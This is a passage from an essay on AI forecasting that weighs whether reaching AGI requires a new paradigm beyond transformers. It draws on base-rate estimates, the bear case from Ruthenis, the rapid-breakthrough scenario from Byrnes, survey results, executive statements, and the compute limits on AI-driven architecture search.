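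The estimate depends more on how big an idea must be to count than on the formula. A more generous list might include skip connections (which let information bypass a layer), the transformer, learning from human feedback, the scaling hypothesis, chain of thought, very large mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning for reasoning. That makes seven ideas in the ten years to 2024. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is 88%.

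Alexander's rule also implies that if known methods would reach AGI in n years, the chance that an idea as big as the transformer arrives first is n/(9 + n). For AGI in three years, that is 25%. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus had a median date of about 2033, which gives 44%. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047, which gives 70%. The last two figures are only illustrations, because those forecasts allow for new ideas as well as known methods. Still, people who expect AGI soonest have the best reason to expect no new paradigm before it.

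A new idea also has to be developed. Alexander notes that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but attributes most of that time to scaling up, which companies have now done. OpenAI's reasoning models support this view, since they went from the first convincing results to a public release in little more than a year. But OpenAI could train them from base models it already had. A new architecture would need its own pre-training, and an agent that learned mainly from experience, as Sutton proposes, might need time to gather that experience.

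Finally, Alexander argues that extrapolating from language models should work even if they eventually fail. If scaling stopped working, he expects that companies would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, and then progress would resume from the same point at the same rate. Something like this happened in 2024, when pre-training seemed to stall and reasoning models were ready. But progress then sped up, so the old trend was a poor guide. A replacement also isn't always ready. Transformer recounts that hand-written rules had overtaken neural networks by 1971, and that AlexNet brought networks back to the front of the field about 40 years later.

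### A shift that was already due

At the end of 2022, an AI safety researcher made a similar extrapolation in an online discussion. The transformer came about five years after the deep learning boom began, and another five years had passed since, so by simple projection the next shift was due. The researcher thought deep learning was roughly one transformer-sized idea away from human-level AI, and gave a 20–30% chance of reaching it in about five years. If another year or two passed without such a shift, the researcher would expect a much longer wait.

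OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, less than two years later. Whether it counts as the next shift depends on the standard. The researcher had ruled out diffusion models, which generate images, because they didn't open up new classes of applications. Reasoning models did open up new classes, including research mathematics and agents that can work for hours, so by that standard the shift arrived roughly on time. If the shift had to replace the transformer, it still hasn't happened.

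The researcher's prediction about the effect of the shift was less accurate. The researcher thought models would be at least human-level once they were as far ahead of the 2020 to 2022 models as those were of pre-transformer systems. The models that prove famous conjectures are arguably that far ahead of GPT-3, but they still fail at more than half of freelance projects. So someone can correctly predict when a new idea will arrive but misjudge how much progress toward AGI it will bring.

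The researcher also considered a route without a new paradigm, in which many GPT-like systems became more intelligent by talking to one another, but thought it had only a 5–10% chance of leading to human-level AI within five years. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked roughly this way on Navier–Stokes, although they were solving one well-defined problem.

### Ruthenis's bear case

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, predicted that none of the known ways of improving models would lead to AGI. Larger pre-training runs would keep lowering the loss, but partly through memorising more facts, which is an easier way to predict text than better reasoning. Reinforcement learning would make models reliable only at fixed kinds of task with easily checked answers. He thought language models mostly solved problems close to ones in their training data, and did poorly on long projects that required many new ideas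 to build on one another.

He expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and estimated that the remaining insights would take "5-15 years, at a rough guess". The new approach might be a slight change to existing language models or something entirely different. He put about 80% probability on this general picture.

One objection in the replies was that language models might reach AGI through many small improvements, none of them decisive. Ruthenis answered that technology doesn't generally develop this way, since nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. A commenter offered the nanoGPT speedrun as a counterexample, because 21 separate innovations produced its fifteenfold gain. There were also many steps between simple networks and the transformer, and a long series of refinements could produce something that people later called a new architecture.

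Another objection was that his scenario needed an implausibly large jump. He imagined little progress towards AGI for years, then a breakthrough that led to human extinction within a year. A critic estimated that progress would have to speed up about eightfold, whereas the move from LSTMs to transformers had less than doubled the rate at which the best models' loss fell. This is a fair reason not to assume that one idea will change everything at once. However, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, and a comparable new idea could use today's computers from the start.

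A third reply compared a language model to a genius with severe amnesia and little ability to stay on task. Such a person would be almost useless at most jobs, but better memory and self-control would fix that without any increase in intelligence. If the analogy is right, the missing pieces may be much smaller than Ruthenis thought.

Much of Ruthenis's evidence now looks out of date. *A Bear Case* predicted that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would bring only minor improvements and that reports of AI making discoveries would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. It also said that if AI solved mathematics, which he didn't expect, that "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". AI still fails on most open problems, but it has come far closer to solving mathematics than he expected.

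His argument about checkable answers has held up better. Models still do worse where answers are hard to check, but they are improving there too, so the gap looks more like slower progress than a fixed limit. His dates could still be right if that progress is too slow or stops.

### A breakthrough with little warning

Steven Byrnes also expects a new paradigm, but thinks the world may have very little time to notice it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, he argues for a scenario in which a small team takes a system from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within months or less, using little computing power. Before that, the approach might exist only in obscure research papers.

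Byrnes bases part of his argument on evolution. People can do quantum mechanics and chimpanzees can't, but evolution never selected for that ability. There also hasn't been enough time since our common ancestor for many complicated new mechanisms to evolve. So a fairly simple change to the brain probably made physics, engineering and much else possible at once. Byrnes thinks a few changes to a program might do the same. He also believes that the human brain does much less computation than today's language models, which would put such a program within reach of a small company.

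A much better method could exist without anyone having found it yet. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook very profitable ideas for long, but it does happen. Suitcases didn't have wheels until long after both were common. The torpedo bat, which moves the thickest part of a baseball bat closer to the hands, became popular only in 2025. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because far more people are searching for better AI than ever searched for a better suitcase. But most of them work on methods close to the transformer, so they could miss something that looks very different.

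Ideas in AI have developed both quickly and slowly. In 2018, little more than one paper had covered pre-training a transformer to generate text, and within seven years language models were reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By contrast, about 40 years passed between the first version of backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, and AlexNet. A new idea today would start with better chips and software than either of those did, so the shorter interval is probably the better guide to how long it would take to develop.

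But seven years is still much more warning than a few months. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs before GPT-3 could learn from examples, and models won medals in contests before they proved famous conjectures. Byrnes's method would have to skip most of these stages or pass through them very quickly. The evolutionary example doesn't show that this is likely, because a person still needs about 20 years and a lot of inherited culture to become a physicist.

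A private breakthrough is easier to imagine. If a company kept one secret for a year, as OpenAI did with reasoning models, extrapolations from public models could be wrong throughout that year without outsiders knowing why.

### What researchers and executives have said

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. As van der Weij summarises it, 76% of respondents thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Fortune (2025) treated the result as support for LeCun, who had said a month earlier that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI.

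The survey question was about scaling alone. Respondents who expected AGI to come from scaling plus better memory could have answered "very unlikely", as could those who wanted to replace neural networks entirely. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, because reasoning models were only a few months old when the report came out. The result is evidence against the strict claim that scale is enough, but it doesn't show how many researchers think the known concepts are insufficient even with refinements.

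The 76% figure also depends on who answered. The Decoder reports 475 participants, and according to van der Weij, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. Many had probably never worked on a frontier model. AAAI (2025) also let people choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI. If no more than 31% answered the AGI questions, the 76% would represent fewer than 120 people.

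Nobody seems to have repeated this question since. The later surveys that Sarma and colleagues describe are about when AGI will arrive or what effects it will have, not which methods will produce it. They also show how much experts can disagree. In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which OpenAI's agents did in 2026. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, while another quarter gave only 30%.

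Altman made his remark about a new architecture in March 2026, when asked which areas of AI were as undervalued as OpenAI had been in 2016. In the same conversation, he said that students then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI, so he apparently didn't think AGI had to wait for the new architecture. Marcus, however, contrasts the remark with a statement 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

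Three months later, Altman was still calling bets against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He conceded that the models seemed much worse than people at very long tasks that require good judgement.

| Date | Who | View | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | LeCun | Just scaling up language models won't reach human level | Scaling alone, though he also expects refinements to fail |
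| March 2025 | 76% of AAAI respondents | Scaling current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI | Scaling alone |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs | Could mean refinements or new concepts |
| March 2026 | Altman | A new architecture could be as big a gain as the transformer | Whether a better design exists, not whether AGI needs it |
| June 2026 | Altman | Betting against scaling is misguided | Continued progress from scaling, with or without refinements |

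Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer brought a 352-fold saving, so another gain of that size would equal more than five years of ordinary progress.

### Could AI find the next idea?

Altman also said that models had become smart enough to help look for such an architecture. Pachocki's forecast of a burst of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027 relies on the same hope. OpenAI had tested its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year before important results began arriving one after another, and Pachocki thinks deep learning research could change just as abruptly.

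He admits that AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but says researchers have often missed simple insights for years. Chain of thought is a good example. GPT-3 had been available for about two years before Kojima and colleagues showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved a model's answers. An AI that tried thousands of simple ideas might have found it much sooner.

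Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite view, that current systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent the architecture that would lead to AGI. If so, people would have to make the breakthrough themselves. This view became harder to believe in 2026, when Claude suggested an important step in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But no publicly known AI system has invented anything in machine learning as basic as the transformer. Pachocki says that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models, but doesn't say what they were.

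The contributions companies have described are refinements. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best ones. It found a 23% speed-up for part of Gemini's architecture, which cut the model's training time by 1%. Matching the transformer's estimated advantage over LSTMs would take nearly 600 successive savings of 1%.

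The need for experiments seriously limits how quickly AI can find a bigger idea. A computer can check a finished proof, but nobody can be sure how well an architecture works at frontier scale without training a large model. The table shows how many designs a company could test with 10²⁶ operations, at about 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Operations per test | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
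| 100 million parameters | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 83 million |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 830,000 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 83 |

AI agents could therefore try a huge number of ideas on small models but only a few dozen on large ones, and small tests can lead them to choose the wrong ideas. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing each design at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows with size, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the transformer. An AI could run these tests with little compute and save the large runs for the most promising designs.

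Waiting for results would still limit the speed-up. Suppose a research project spends half its time on ideas and programming and half on experiments that can't go faster. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the whole project is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the project would only be twice as fast. AI could speed the project up further by choosing experiments well enough to need fewer of them, but that takes the kind of judgement that METR found lacking.

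These limits make a sudden rush of discoveries less likely than in mathematics, but they don't rule out a single important one. The forecasts based on past gaps assume that people will keep doing most of the searching, so the next idea may arrive sooner than predicted if agents take over much of that work. If an AI found the missing idea, the known concepts would have been enough to build the system that found it, though not enough for AGI on their own. An early sign of such a discovery would be an AI-designed architecture whose lead over a well-tuned transformer kept growing as models got larger.
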